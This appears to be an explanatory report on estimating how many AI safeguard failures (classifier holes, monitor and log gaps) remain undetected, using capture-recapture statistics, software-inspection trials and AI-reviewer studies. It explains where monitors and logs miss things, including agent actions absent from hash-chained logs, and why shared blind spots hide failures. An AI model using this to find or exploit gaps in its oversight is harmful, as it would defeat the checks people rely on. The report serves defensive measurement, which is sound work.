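# Estimating how many undetected safeguard failures an AI lab still has

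## What is being estimated and how overlap between finders can reveal it

Labs that build large AI models use safeguards to prevent or detect harm. They train the models to refuse certain requests. Classifiers, usually smaller models that sort text into permitted and forbidden, screen inputs and outputs. Monitors watch AI agents at work, access rules limit who can do what, and logs keep a record for later review. All of these fail sometimes, so labs have staff, outside testers and other AI models look for failures. After some months, a lab has a list of the failures they found but doesn't know how many remain. Ecologists have the same problem when counting fish in a lake, as do software engineers when counting bugs, and both have developed ways to estimate how many they haven't seen from those they have.

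A safeguard failure is any case in which a safeguard does not do what it is there for. Some failures are holes that an attacker can use to get a dangerous answer or action out of a model. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), addresses this kind and defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Other failures are internal lapses that need no attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted eleven months, which the AI company Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The setting that switched off the classifier's blocking also switched off its logging, so the missing filter triggered no alarm.

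### Three quantities behind one question

"How many are left?" can refer to three quantities. The first is the number of undiscovered failures. The second is the unseen probability, which is the chance that the next observation (a test or a live conversation) shows a failure nobody has seen before. The third is the rate of harm in use, which is how often the safeguards fail in real conversations. People who worry about damage usually want this third quantity.

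A made-up example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a model has 101 failures. A hundred are obscure, and each has a one in ten million chance of being triggered by an ordinary conversation. The other is common, with a one in ten thousand chance. At a million conversations a day, the obscure failures together cause about 10 incidents daily and the common one causes about 100. Fixing every obscure failure would remove 99% of the failures but only 9% of the incidents, while fixing just the common one would remove 91% of the incidents. If the lab has found the common failure but not yet fixed it, 100 failures are undiscovered and the unseen probability, the chance that a conversation triggers one of them, is one in 100,000, but there are still about 110 incidents a day.

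Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, give an exact formula for the harm rate. An operational profile assigns each possible input t the probability Q(t) that it occurs in real use. The probability of failure is the sum of Q(t) over all the inputs on which the program fails, and the number of separate defects is not a term in that sum. Testers who are good at finding failures may therefore improve the software very little if the failures they find almost never occur in operation. There is some evidence that faults in real software differ this way in how often they cause failures. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, cite a 1984 observation by Adams that a small proportion of the latent faults causes most failures in operation. They also report that, in two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults that testers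 found before release were in modules that showed almost no faults afterwards.

The number of holes still matters. Frankl and colleagues weighed a bug only by how often it causes a failure, not by how bad the consequences are. More importantly for safeguards, attackers do not draw their inputs from the operational profile. They keep searching until they find a hole, and a determined attacker may find in a week one that ordinary users would meet once in ten million conversations. The failure rate in use is the natural quantity to estimate for accidental harm, but for deliberate misuse the number of holes, and how hard they are to find, seems more relevant.

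The unseen probability helps a lab decide whether to keep testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species and calls this quantity the discovery probability. Its inverse is the expected number of further tests before a new failure appears, which is 100,000 ordinary conversations in the example above. The probability depends on how the lab tests as well as on the system. If the lab brings in a new team with different habits, the unseen probability can jump even though the number of failures stays the same. The usual estimate requires little more than a count of the singletons, the failures observed exactly once.

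### Two finders and their overlap

The number of failures left is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it includes failures that almost nothing triggers. The oldest method of estimating it needs two finders, where a finder is any person, team, tool or AI model that searches for failures.

Suppose team A finds 20 failures and team B, working separately, finds 15, and 10 failures are on both lists. Team B found half of what A found. If A's list is a fair sample of all the failures, then B presumably found about half of all of them too, so the total is about 30. The two lists together hold 25 distinct failures, which leaves about 5 undetected.

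The algebra is short. Let N be the unknown total, and let A catch any given failure with probability p1 and B with probability p2. If the two work independently, both catch a given failure with probability p1 × p2, and the expected overlap is N × p1 × p2. Nobody knows the two probabilities, but if A found n1 failures and B found n2, then n1/N and n2/N estimate them. Putting these in, and writing m for the overlap that the lab observed, gives

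m = N × (n1/N) × (n2/N), and so N = n1 × n2 / m.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, derive it this way before going on to estimate deaths in Gaza from three incomplete lists. The formula bears the names of Petersen, who worked on plaice in the 1890s, and Lincoln, who counted waterfowl in 1930. The wider family of methods goes by the name capture-recapture. Sometimes it is handier to work with the four possible outcomes for a failure:

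| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 10 | 10 |
| A missed it | 5 | unknown |

If the two teams find failures independently, the estimated number that both missed is the number only the first team found times the number only the second team found, divided by the number both found. Here that is 10 × 5 / 10 = 5. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this calculation to estimate how many deaths neither the official records nor the churches had registered.

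With small numbers the simple formula tends to run high, and with no overlap at all it divides by zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and takes one off at the end:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1,

which gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or 29.5. It comes with a variance, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]. For the two teams that is 11.6, so the standard error is 3.4 and the usual 95% interval runs from about 23 to 36. The bottom of that range is impossible, since the lab already knows of 25 failures. Read sensibly, it allows anything from 0 to 11 failures still out there, around a best guess of 4 or 5. The correction is no cure for thin data either. In the simulations of *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025), Chapman's form itself came out too low when the overlap to be expected was small.

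The estimate is very sensitive to m, the number of failures both teams found. If the teams had shared 5 failures instead of 10, the simple formula would give a total of 60, with 30 known and 30 left, and the search would look half done rather than nearly finished.

### What has to hold, and which way it goes wrong

Dulce Rubio and colleagues list four assumptions, all of which an AI lab can unintentionally violate: the population stays fixed, the lists contain no identification errors, captures are independent, and every member is equally likely to be caught.

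The formula assumes a fixed population, meaning that both teams search the same set of failures. Labs break this assumption when they patch failures or ship new models between the two searches. Suppose the lab fixes ten of A's 20 failures before B starts, including five that B would have found. B now reports 10 failures, of which 5 match A's list, and the formula gives 40 instead of the true original total of 30. The lab would think that 15 failures remained undetected instead of 5. Failures that arrive between the two searches have a similar effect, because A had no chance to find them. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a survey in Cambodia, describes the same bias from children who moved in or out between two counts. A lab can avoid this by having both teams test one frozen version, or at least by keeping A's findings unpatched in a test copy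 until B is done.

To match reports correctly, the lab must decide which ones describe the same failure, a step called deduplication. Missed matches push the estimate up and false matches push it down, as *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic* explains for lists of the dead in Yemen, where many people share a name. If the lab overlooks three of the ten shared failures, the estimate rises from 30 to 43. If it wrongly matches two pairs of reports, the estimate falls to 25. Reports of things that are not failures also push the estimate up, because they lengthen one team's list and rarely match anything on the other.

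Matching requires a rule for what counts as one failure, and there is no standard rule. If a classifier misses the same request in three languages, that could be one failure or three. Frankl and colleagues argue that even in ordinary programs "a fault" has no unique definition. Programmers usually name a fault after the change that made the failure go away, but a different team would have made a different change, and a clever programmer can often find one change that fixes two apparently unrelated problems. Frankl and colleagues instead use the failure region, which is the set of inputs that a given fix repairs. A lab could similarly count two reports as one failure if the same fix would close both, though this rule becomes very coarse when the fix is retraining a model, which can repair many things at once. Anthropic's missing filter is one failure under this rule, because it was a single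 setting, but 133 million if the lab counts exposed conversations. Either count is defensible for some purpose. An estimate of "failures left" is in the units of whatever rule the lab chose, and the lab has to choose it before looking at the overlap.

Independence means that A's finding a failure makes B neither more nor less likely to find it. Two teams that read the same published attacks or share notes will tend to find the same failures. This positive dependence increases the overlap, so the estimate comes out too low. Negative dependence reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes this effect for Norwegian registers of deaths at work. A sensible division of labour in a lab also creates negative dependence. If A takes biology and B takes cybersecurity, their lists will barely overlap, and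 the estimate of undetected failures will be far too high. Outside attackers and internal auditors also tend to find different failures, since an attacker is unlikely to notice a missing log entry.

Automated finders can also share biases. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a keyword search and a semantic search as its two finders on a sample of 2,000 markets. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 flagged by both, which gives a Chapman estimate of 91. Because the two searches are probably biased toward the same markets, the paper treats this estimate as a diagnostic rather than a population total.

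Equal catchability is the assumption least likely to hold for safeguards, because some failures are easy for everyone to find. Catchability is the probability that a given finder finds a given failure. A lab might have 20 easy failures that each of two teams finds with probability one half, and 100 hard ones that each team finds with probability one tenth. Each team can expect to find 20 failures, and about 6 of these will be found by both teams, five of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 20 × 20 / 6, or about 67, but there are actually 120. The teams have found 34 different failures between them, so the lab would estimate that 33 remain undetected when 86 do.

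If catchability varies from failure to failure, the expected overlap is N times the product of the two teams' average catchabilities, plus N times the covariance between the teams' catchabilities. When both teams find the same failures easy, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low, even if the teams never communicate. The estimate is too high when one team's easy failures are the other's hard ones. If at least one team samples all failures evenly, the covariance is zero and the formula still holds. A second team with very different methods is therefore more useful than a second team of equal skill, unless the methods differ so much that the teams are searching for separate sets of failures.

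Splitting the failures into groups and estimating each group separately partly fixes the problem. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* did this where its two sources differed in the kinds of people they recorded. In the example, this gives the correct totals of 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 for the easy group and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 for the hard group. But the second figure depends on a single shared failure, and the lab would have to know which failures were hard. Statisticians have also built models that let catchability vary, and researchers have tried several of them on software reviewers.

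A lab cannot tell from its own two lists whether they are independent. The table above has three known cells, and any number in the fourth is compatible with them. If a find by A triples the odds that B finds the same failure, the fourth cell holds 15 failures instead of 5, and the other three cells are the same. Testing two sources for dependence takes a third, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out, but a third source still leaves the lab with an untestable assumption. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that with any number of lists, some untestable assumption has to link what is on the lists to what is on none of them, and that models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. The paper advises against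 publishing an estimate when nobody can justify such an assumption from the context. A lab that followed this advice might never publish a number. A less strict option would be to give the range of estimates that goes with a plausible range of dependence, such as 5 to 15 failures left if the odds ratio is between one and three.

### When an estimate deserves trust

The coverage of an interval is how often it contains the true value over repeated use. A method is calibrated if it has the coverage it claims, so that its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. A lab needs intervals that are calibrated and also narrow enough to act on. For the two teams above, "at least 25 failures" is always right, but it sets no upper limit.

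Chapman's interval accounts only for chance in which finder found what. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clean example in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They sampled a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to some 175,000 files, and counted the places where one file uses something that another file defines. The compiled proof records all 88,003 of these uses, so it served as both one finder and the known truth. The other finder was a simple text search, and about 18% of its matches were false. The resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. At those counts, Chapman's variance formula gives a standard error of around 350, so a 95% interval would be about 1,400 wide and would miss the true number by nearly 19,000. More data would have narrowed the interval without correcting this error.

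Nothing in the estimate itself shows when it is wrong. Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, complains that capture-recapture gives managers no way to tell a good estimate from an outlier. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found that estimates from records of AI agents also gave no sign when their assumptions failed. Calibration therefore requires cases where the answer is known. A lab can create them with planted faults, which are defects it inserts on purpose to measure what share its finders catch. If a lab has only one stream of findings and no second team to compare it with, it can use a reliability growth curve, which plots the cumulative failures found against time or effort and extends the line to predict how many are still to come.

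## Independent reviewers of software, human and AI

In a software inspection, several people read the design or code before anyone runs the software, and list the defects they see. Engineers then have to decide whether to fix those defects and move on or to read the document again. In 1992 Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs proposed basing this decision on an estimate of how many defects every reviewer had missed. They treated each reviewer's list as one capture and calculated the estimate from the overlap between lists.

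Software teams had little besides capture-recapture for estimating how many defects an inspection had missed. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average, and a Hewlett-Packard survey in which over half of respondents had never inspected anything twice. Eick and colleagues had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the reviewers said they did. This is weak support, though perhaps not worthless. In a later study by El Emam and colleagues, professional reviewers guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error of their guesses was zero. Capture-recapture therefore has to be more accurate than reviewers' own guesses to justify the extra work.

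In a 2015 column for USENIX, Geer asked whether capture-recapture could help determine whether security holes are sparse or dense, since the answer affects whether patching them one by one is a sensible policy.

### One table and four models

The estimate starts from a table showing which reviewers found which defects. In this made-up example, four reviewers found twelve distinct defects in total, and a 1 means that the reviewer found the defect.

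| Defect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Reviewer B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Reviewer C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Reviewer D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Times found | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |

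The simplest model gives every reviewer the same chance of finding every defect. A slightly richer one lets skill vary, so that reviewer i finds each defect with probability p_i. If the reviewers work independently, the share of defects that all of them miss is the product of the shares that each of them misses. Write D for the number of distinct defects found, n_i for the number that reviewer i found, and k for the number of reviewers. The estimate is the N that solves

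1 − D/N = (1 − n1/N) × (1 − n2/N) × … × (1 − nk/N).

With two reviewers, this reduces to the basic two-finder formula. For the four reviewers in the table, it gives a total of 12.8 defects. The equal-skill model replaces each n_i with the average, 6.25, and gives 12.9. Both models imply that the four reviewers missed about one defect.

Both models assume that all defects are equally hard to find, which is doubtful because two defects in the table appeared on every list and five appeared on only one. Two estimators allow for unequal difficulty but assume that the reviewers are equally skilled.

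The jackknife, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978, starts from what happens to the list when one reviewer drops out. The list loses the singletons that only this reviewer found. With f1 singletons in all, the average loss is f1/k, here 5/4 or 1.25 defects. Now suppose that the number missed shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of reviewers. Then three reviewers would miss 5 defects and four would miss 3.75, which is the only pair of numbers in that proportion that differs by 1.25. In general,

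N = D + f1 × (k − 1)/k,

which is 15.75 for the table. A second-order version also uses the loss when two reviewers drop out at once. Writing f2 for the number of defects found exactly twice, it is

N = D + f1 × (2k − 3)/k − f2 × (k − 2)²/(k(k − 1)),

or 17.25.

Chao's estimator of 1987 compares f1 with f2 directly. If many defects turned up once and few turned up twice, then a good many probably turned up zero times:

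N = D + ((k − 1)/k) × f1²/(2 × f2).

This gives 15.1. With the expected values of f1 and f2, the formula gives a number no larger than the expected number of missed defects, whatever the mixture of easy and hard ones. It therefore estimates a lower bound. It can't show how far the true number is above that bound, because a defect that almost no reviewer could find isn't counted in f1 or f2. Many users leave out the factor (k − 1)/k, which makes little difference over twenty nights of trapping mice but doubles the estimate of missed defects when there are only two reviewers.

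The last standard model lets both reviewer skill and defect difficulty vary. It calculates the chance that a reviewer finds a defect by multiplying a number for the reviewer by a number for the defect. Chao and colleagues built an estimator for this case in 1992. Of the 25 finds in the table, 5 are singletons, meaning defects that only one reviewer found, so the reviewers have covered roughly 80% of the defects they are able to catch, weighted by how easy each is to find. Dividing the 12 defects found by 0.8 gives 15, and a further correction for how unevenly the finds are spread across the defects raises the estimate to about 17.

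For the same twelve detected defects, the estimated number still undetected is one, three or five, depending on the model. Finding out which model to trust requires testing them on documents with a known number of defects.

### Trials on documents with known defects

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used documents with known defects from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Two were specifications written for teaching, one for a cash machine and one for a parking garage. They contained 29 and 27 defects, all mistakes made during writing. The other two described ground software for satellites and contained 15 to 18 defects, which had been found later in development and which the experimenters put back. Each document had two slightly different versions, making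 eight in all. Six to eight professionals read each version independently.

To see how the number of reviewers matters, Briand and colleagues took every possible pair of reviewers for each document, then every possible trio, and so on up to six, and ran the estimators on each combination. They called an estimator usable if its median error was within 20% of the truth and it did not produce wild outliers. These are the median errors for small teams:

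| Model | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | −36% | −28% |
| Reviewers differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero, but they occasionally gave absurd results. The worst estimate for a team of three was fifteen times the true number. No estimator passed with fewer than four reviewers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, an earlier report on these data by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, had reached the same result. With four or more reviewers, the jackknife had a low median error, though its errors still varied widely, and it always gave an answer. Briand and colleagues recommend it for teams of that size.

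Letting defects differ in difficulty improved the estimates a good deal, while letting reviewers differ in skill added little. Briand and colleagues attribute the small effect of reviewer skill to the maturity of NASA's staff, so it may not hold for a mixture of novices and experts. Once a document had about twelve defects, having more of them barely improved the median error.

The trial was easier than real use would be. The experimenters knew every defect in advance, so they had no false reports to worry about, and two people merged the lists so that a defect described in two ways counted once. A lab has no list of the real defects to consult when it decides which reports are true and which describe the same defect. Even under the trial's easier conditions, the estimates were mostly too low, which is the more dangerous error for someone deciding whether to stop looking.

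One remedy is to measure a method's usual error on past cases and correct for it. If estimates are usually 52% too low, the correction is to multiply them by 1/(1 − 0.52), or about 2.1. Briand and colleagues tried this, taking the correction from seven documents and applying it to the eighth. The median error over all documents moved close to zero, but individual estimates that had been far too low stayed far too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high. The correction also increases the scatter, because multiplying an estimate by 2.1 multiplies its variance by 2.1 squared. With two reviewers, the variance of the jackknife rose 3.7-fold on average. A lab that carried a correction factor from one model release to the next would face the same problems, and its releases probably differ more than NASA's documents did.

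### Two reviewers, and reviewers who are not independent

Two reviewers are the common case in practice, and El-Emam and Laitenberger reached a more favorable conclusion about them. They simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects under 48 conditions, with a thousand inspections for each, varying the reviewers' skill and the share and difficulty of the hard defects. They also judged estimates by a different test, which was whether they led to the right decision about whether the team had found enough defects. An estimate can be well off and still pass. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the team has found 20 and its target is to find 57% of them. An estimate of 24 is 20% too low, but the decision to stop is correct.

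By this test Chapman's estimator did best, largely because it still gives an answer when the two lists do not overlap. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend it, though they say that the results are "not fully satisfying". The recommendation looks generous given their figures, and it rests on a comparison with never reading anything twice, which is easy to beat. Chapman's median estimate was not above the true number of defects in any of the 48 conditions, and in most it was well below. In one condition, two skilled reviewers faced 10 easy defects and 20 hard ones. They found 41% of the defects on average, far short of the target, so the right decision was nearly always to read again. Chapman's estimator led to the right decision in 19 of the 1,000 inspections, because the overlap consisted almost entirely of easy defects and the document therefore looked nearly clean.

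The jackknife fared worse. With two reviewers its formula is D + f1/2, and f1 cannot exceed D, so the estimate can never be more than one and a half times the number of defects already found. A team that uses it will therefore conclude that it has found at least two thirds of the defects, however poor the inspection. With a target of 57%, the jackknife therefore never indicated that a second reading was needed. Chao's estimator for defects of varying difficulty overestimated instead. In one condition with two equally good reviewers and equally hard defects, its estimate was 47% too high, about what one would expect from leaving out the factor (k − 1)/k.

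All of these models assume that reviewers work independently. In 1997 Ebrahimi extended the model that allows for differences in reviewers' skill so that it also covers reviewers who collaborate or specialise. Briand and colleagues left this estimator out of their comparison because the NASA reviewers had neither collaborated nor specialised, so their data could not show whether it works. In 1995 Wohlin and colleagues tried a simpler method on a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. They grouped the errors by how many reviewers had found them and made a separate estimate for each group. Without grouping, the estimates were too low. With one grouping rule they were still too low, but by less, and with another they were too high, so the result depended on the choice of rule. Theodoro, reviewing this literature, writes that the method fails in software inspection when reviewers are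 not independent.

### AI reviewers and repeated runs

It is hard for a software team to find four or more people to read the same document without talking to each other. AI reviewers remove that obstacle. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), one AI scan of a small program cost between 6 and 36 US cents. A lab can afford to run a model a hundred times, but this only helps if the runs differ enough to count as more than one reviewer.

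Tal and colleagues, who work for the security company Snyk, tested this on ten small web applications. They ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on every application, with the same prompt each time. For reference they used the 44 findings of Snyk's own scanner, a conventional program that gives the same output on every run. When a model found something on the reference list it usually found it every time: 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five runs. (The count treats each configuration separately, so one defect can appear in it several times.)

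When a reviewer repeats the same findings from run to run, the estimate of remaining defects comes out too low. Every finding that Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort reported appeared in at least two of its five runs. Without findings unique to one run, the jackknife and Chao's estimator both give an estimate of zero remaining defects, yet this configuration missed about a third of the reference findings on average. The five runs had the same blind spots, so they behaved much like one review counted five times.

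By contrast, of the 161 findings outside the reference list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 24 in two. From these counts, Chao's formula estimates that about 107 more findings have yet to appear. But many of the 161 were probably wrong or irrelevant, so most of the 107 may not be defects.

Repetition across runs only partly separates real defects from false ones. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user's input run as a database command, but the function only printed its text and had no database behind it. In another, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed, and this one was probably real. Snyk sells the scanner used as the benchmark, so the models' scores against it deserve some caution, though the repeatability figures depend on it less.

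There is a standard way to express how little a repeated run adds. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models repeated judgments by an AI as correlated: each item has its own probability of receiving a given label, and those probabilities vary from item to item. If r is the correlation between two runs on the same item, then for estimating an average rate k runs carry the information of

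k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, ten runs are worth 1.2, and no number of runs is ever worth more than 1.25.

### Different models on the same code

If repeated runs of one model share its blind spots, the natural next step is to use several models. Cloudflare, which scans its own code with AI, says it treats models as interchangeable parts partly because a single model tends to look at code "through the exact same lens".

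*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from five companies on four plugins for the website software WordPress. Each plugin had one known and recently published vulnerability. Every model reviewed each plugin three times with each of five prompts, producing 360 reports in total. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known vulnerability in 63% of its attempts, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.5, in 35%. Newer models have since replaced most of these and may well find more.

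The three leading commercial models were better at finding an SQL injection, while the models that anyone can download and run were better at finding a flaw that let an outsider run code on the server. A team that used both kinds would therefore have found more than a team that used only one. Naming the type of flaw in the prompt helped, but longer and more elaborate instructions made little difference.

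The fourth plugin had a stored cross-site scripting vulnerability, which lets an attacker leave code on a page that runs when later visitors open it. Six models, each given five prompts with three runs per prompt, failed to find it in all 90 attempts. They found the other three vulnerabilities 167 times in total. An analyst who knew only about those successes would see three vulnerabilities, each found many times, and no singletons, so every estimator in this section would give an estimate of zero remaining vulnerabilities. One case cannot show how common shared blind spots are, but it does show that models from different companies can all miss the same vulnerability, even with varied prompts and repeated runs.

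Google's Gemini model gave the same outcome in all three runs for 95% of the combinations of plugin and prompt, the highest figure of the six models, but it also had the most vulnerabilities that it missed in every run. The two Qwen models were consistent in only 50% of combinations. The less consistent models might be better reviewers for an overlap estimate, since a flaw found in only one of three runs is at least counted as a singleton.

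AI reviewers may also share a tendency to stop too early. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kabra and colleagues (2025) had an AI model insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities into each of thousands of source files, then asked five models, including the one that had inserted them, to list every type present. In files written in C, the best model overall, Llama-3.3-70B, found 94% of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file, 62% when there were three, 54% with five and 46% with nine. Results fell similarly in C++ and JavaScript, but in Python the same model's detection rate rose from 51% with one vulnerability to 59% with nine. *MultiVulnBench*, a later benchmark of 20,000 files by an overlapping team (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues), reports the same decline and calls it count bias. The models in *Beyond Single Bugs* were already old in 2025, and current ones are far stronger,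 so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

When a model stops before listing every vulnerability, the effect on the estimate depends on which ones it lists. If a file has nine vulnerabilities and two reviewers each report four at random, they will share 16/9, or about 1.8, on average, and the two-finder formula gives roughly the right answer of nine. If both report the four most conspicuous, they share all four, and the formula gives four. The underestimate comes from the reviewers stopping at the same place, not from each finding few vulnerabilities.

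The figures for C suggest that an AI reviewer that catches a single known flaw 94% of the time might miss more than half the flaws in a badly flawed file. A lab that measured only the 94% could wrongly conclude that just 6% of flaws slip through.

### Errors that AI judges share

Many labs also use AI models as judges to decide whether an output is acceptable. Judges that make the same mistakes will miss the same failures. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test with 14 AI judges, in which a majority vote reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the vote should have removed most of the error. Missing or garbled answers, nearly 10% of the total, explain some of the shortfall. Treating an output as invalid when at least four judges objected reduced the worst-case error to 2.8%. This suggests that the judges share a bias towards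 approval, so a majority can wrongly accept an output that a few judges have correctly marked as bad.

Errors by different AI models are not always strongly correlated. NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* used three models from different companies to grade another model's reasoning, with the aim of finding graders whose errors were unrelated. The largest correlation between any two graders' errors was about 1.2%, though the models were much older ones, such as GPT-4-Turbo. Graders with unrelated errors can still miss many of the same faults, and two of these three were bad at noticing wrong reasoning. If two graders each independently miss 80% of the faults, they will both miss 64% of them. Capture-recapture is designed for this situation, and with enough faults it could estimate that 64% quite well. How strongly errors correlate seems to depend on the task and the models, so a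 lab would have to measure it itself.

### Attempts to count with AI reviewers

At least two projects have applied capture-recapture to AI reviewers. Hirashima's VSAT (2026) estimates how complete an AI security audit of a web application is. As Theodoro describes it, the audit examines the application through several "lenses", and each lens counts as one capture occasion, like a reviewer in a software inspection. The overlap between their findings indicates how much all the lenses missed.

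Running one model with several lenses is attractive because each lens takes little work to add, but the design can produce two opposing errors. Blind spots shared by every lens lower the estimate, and aiming the lenses at different types of flaw raises it. Suppose an application has 40 flaws and the model is blind to 10 of them. Of the other 30, half concern injection and half concern access rights. One lens finds 60% of the injection flaws and 10% of the access flaws, and the other does the reverse. Each lens finds 10.5 flaws on average, with 1.8 in common, so the two-finder formula gives a total of 61. This is above the true 40 because specialisation raises the estimate by more than the blind spot lowers it. With slightly different numbers, the two errors would cancel and the estimate would be accurate only by accident.

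Takamatsu and colleagues describe a real case of two lists that overlap less than chance would predict. In an earlier study, they had searched a body of mathematics for citations by label and by name. An author who cites a result by its label doesn't need to also cite it by name, so the second search recovered only 21.4% of the citations by label. Taken at face value, the overlap implied that the searches had covered about 27 to 35% of all citations. Because they had no true count for comparison, they treated the figure only as a conditional guideline.

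The other project, by Kansal (2026), used AI models as judges of labelled data and tried to estimate how many labels were wrong. Theodoro reports that the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count of the errors found. This is probably a common problem where judges rarely catch the same errors. For two independent judges who each catch 30% of the errors, Chapman's variance formula gives a standard error of about 70% of the estimate, divided by the square root of the number of errors that both catch. If both catch the same four errors, a 95% interval would extend about 70% either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 10% would take nearly 200 errors caught by both.

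Label errors are easier to estimate. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) re-annotated a subset of examples and computed an exact confidence interval for the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. If experts recheck 200 labels picked at random and find 20 wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 15%. This method requires the experts to be right, but it doesn't assume that judges are independent, because the labels are picked at random. A lab can do the same with anything it has a full list of, such as recorded conversations, but not with holes in a safeguard, since nobody has a list of them.

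### What variety buys

The best mix of reviewers for finding failures differs from the best mix for estimating how many remain. To find as many failures as possible, a lab wants reviewers that are as varied as possible, combining several models, prompts aimed at different types of failure, conventional scanners and people. The results from Snyk and from the WordPress plugins both favour this. To estimate how many failures remain, the lab wants reviewers whose chances of finding a given failure are unrelated, which is a narrower requirement than variety. El-Emam and Laitenberger advise that two reviewers should neither look for different defects nor share a specialism. A lab could do both by having a few general reviewers examine the whole system for the estimate, then bringing in the specialists.

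A lab can measure whether two reviewers are close enough to independent by testing them on a system with a known number of failures. Suppose the system has 30 failures, reviewer A finds 12 and reviewer B finds 10. Independent reviewers would share 12 × 10 / 30 = 4 on average. If A and B share 8, the two-finder formula gives 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, half the true number. The lab could then change the model, prompt or training data one at a time to see which change brings the ratio of actual to expected overlap closest to 1. This would require many known failures, because when the expected overlap is only 4, the actual overlap can be 2 or 6 by chance.

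The ratio holds for the test system, but the lab wants to apply it to the real one. Briand and colleagues found that a correction learned on seven documents failed on the eighth, even though the reviewers' profession, the kind of document and the way of reading were the same. With AI reviewers, the source of the known failures is a further concern. If earlier reviewers caught them, the test leaves out the type of failure that 90 attempts on the WordPress plugin missed, and the reviewers will seem to find a larger share of failures than they do.

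## Counting AI agent actions that no log recorded

An AI agent acts through tool calls, for example to send an email, change a database record or run a script. If a call is missing from the log, people who later review the agent's work will not know it happened. The log has then failed as a safeguard, with no record of the failure. Theodoro uses capture-recapture to estimate how many actions are missing from every one of several incomplete logs. In all five of its studies, a separate program counted every action, so it was possible to check how often the estimate's interval contained the true number.

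### An intact log can still be incomplete

Engineers often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. But the fingerprints still match if the software never wrote an entry, or if the newest entries are lost from the end of the chain.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) deliberately made a system lose log entries. The system decides whether each tool call may go ahead and records the decision in a hash chain. Shaw set its database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the record, and every chain still passed verification. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder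 for agents and lists completeness as a non-goal.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains on an agent's own log cannot show that the log is complete, because leaving out an action changes none of the remaining entries. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a signed log verifies and lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The omission is detectable only because the gateway kept its own record. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require many high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would prove or disprove a claim such as "every action is logged".

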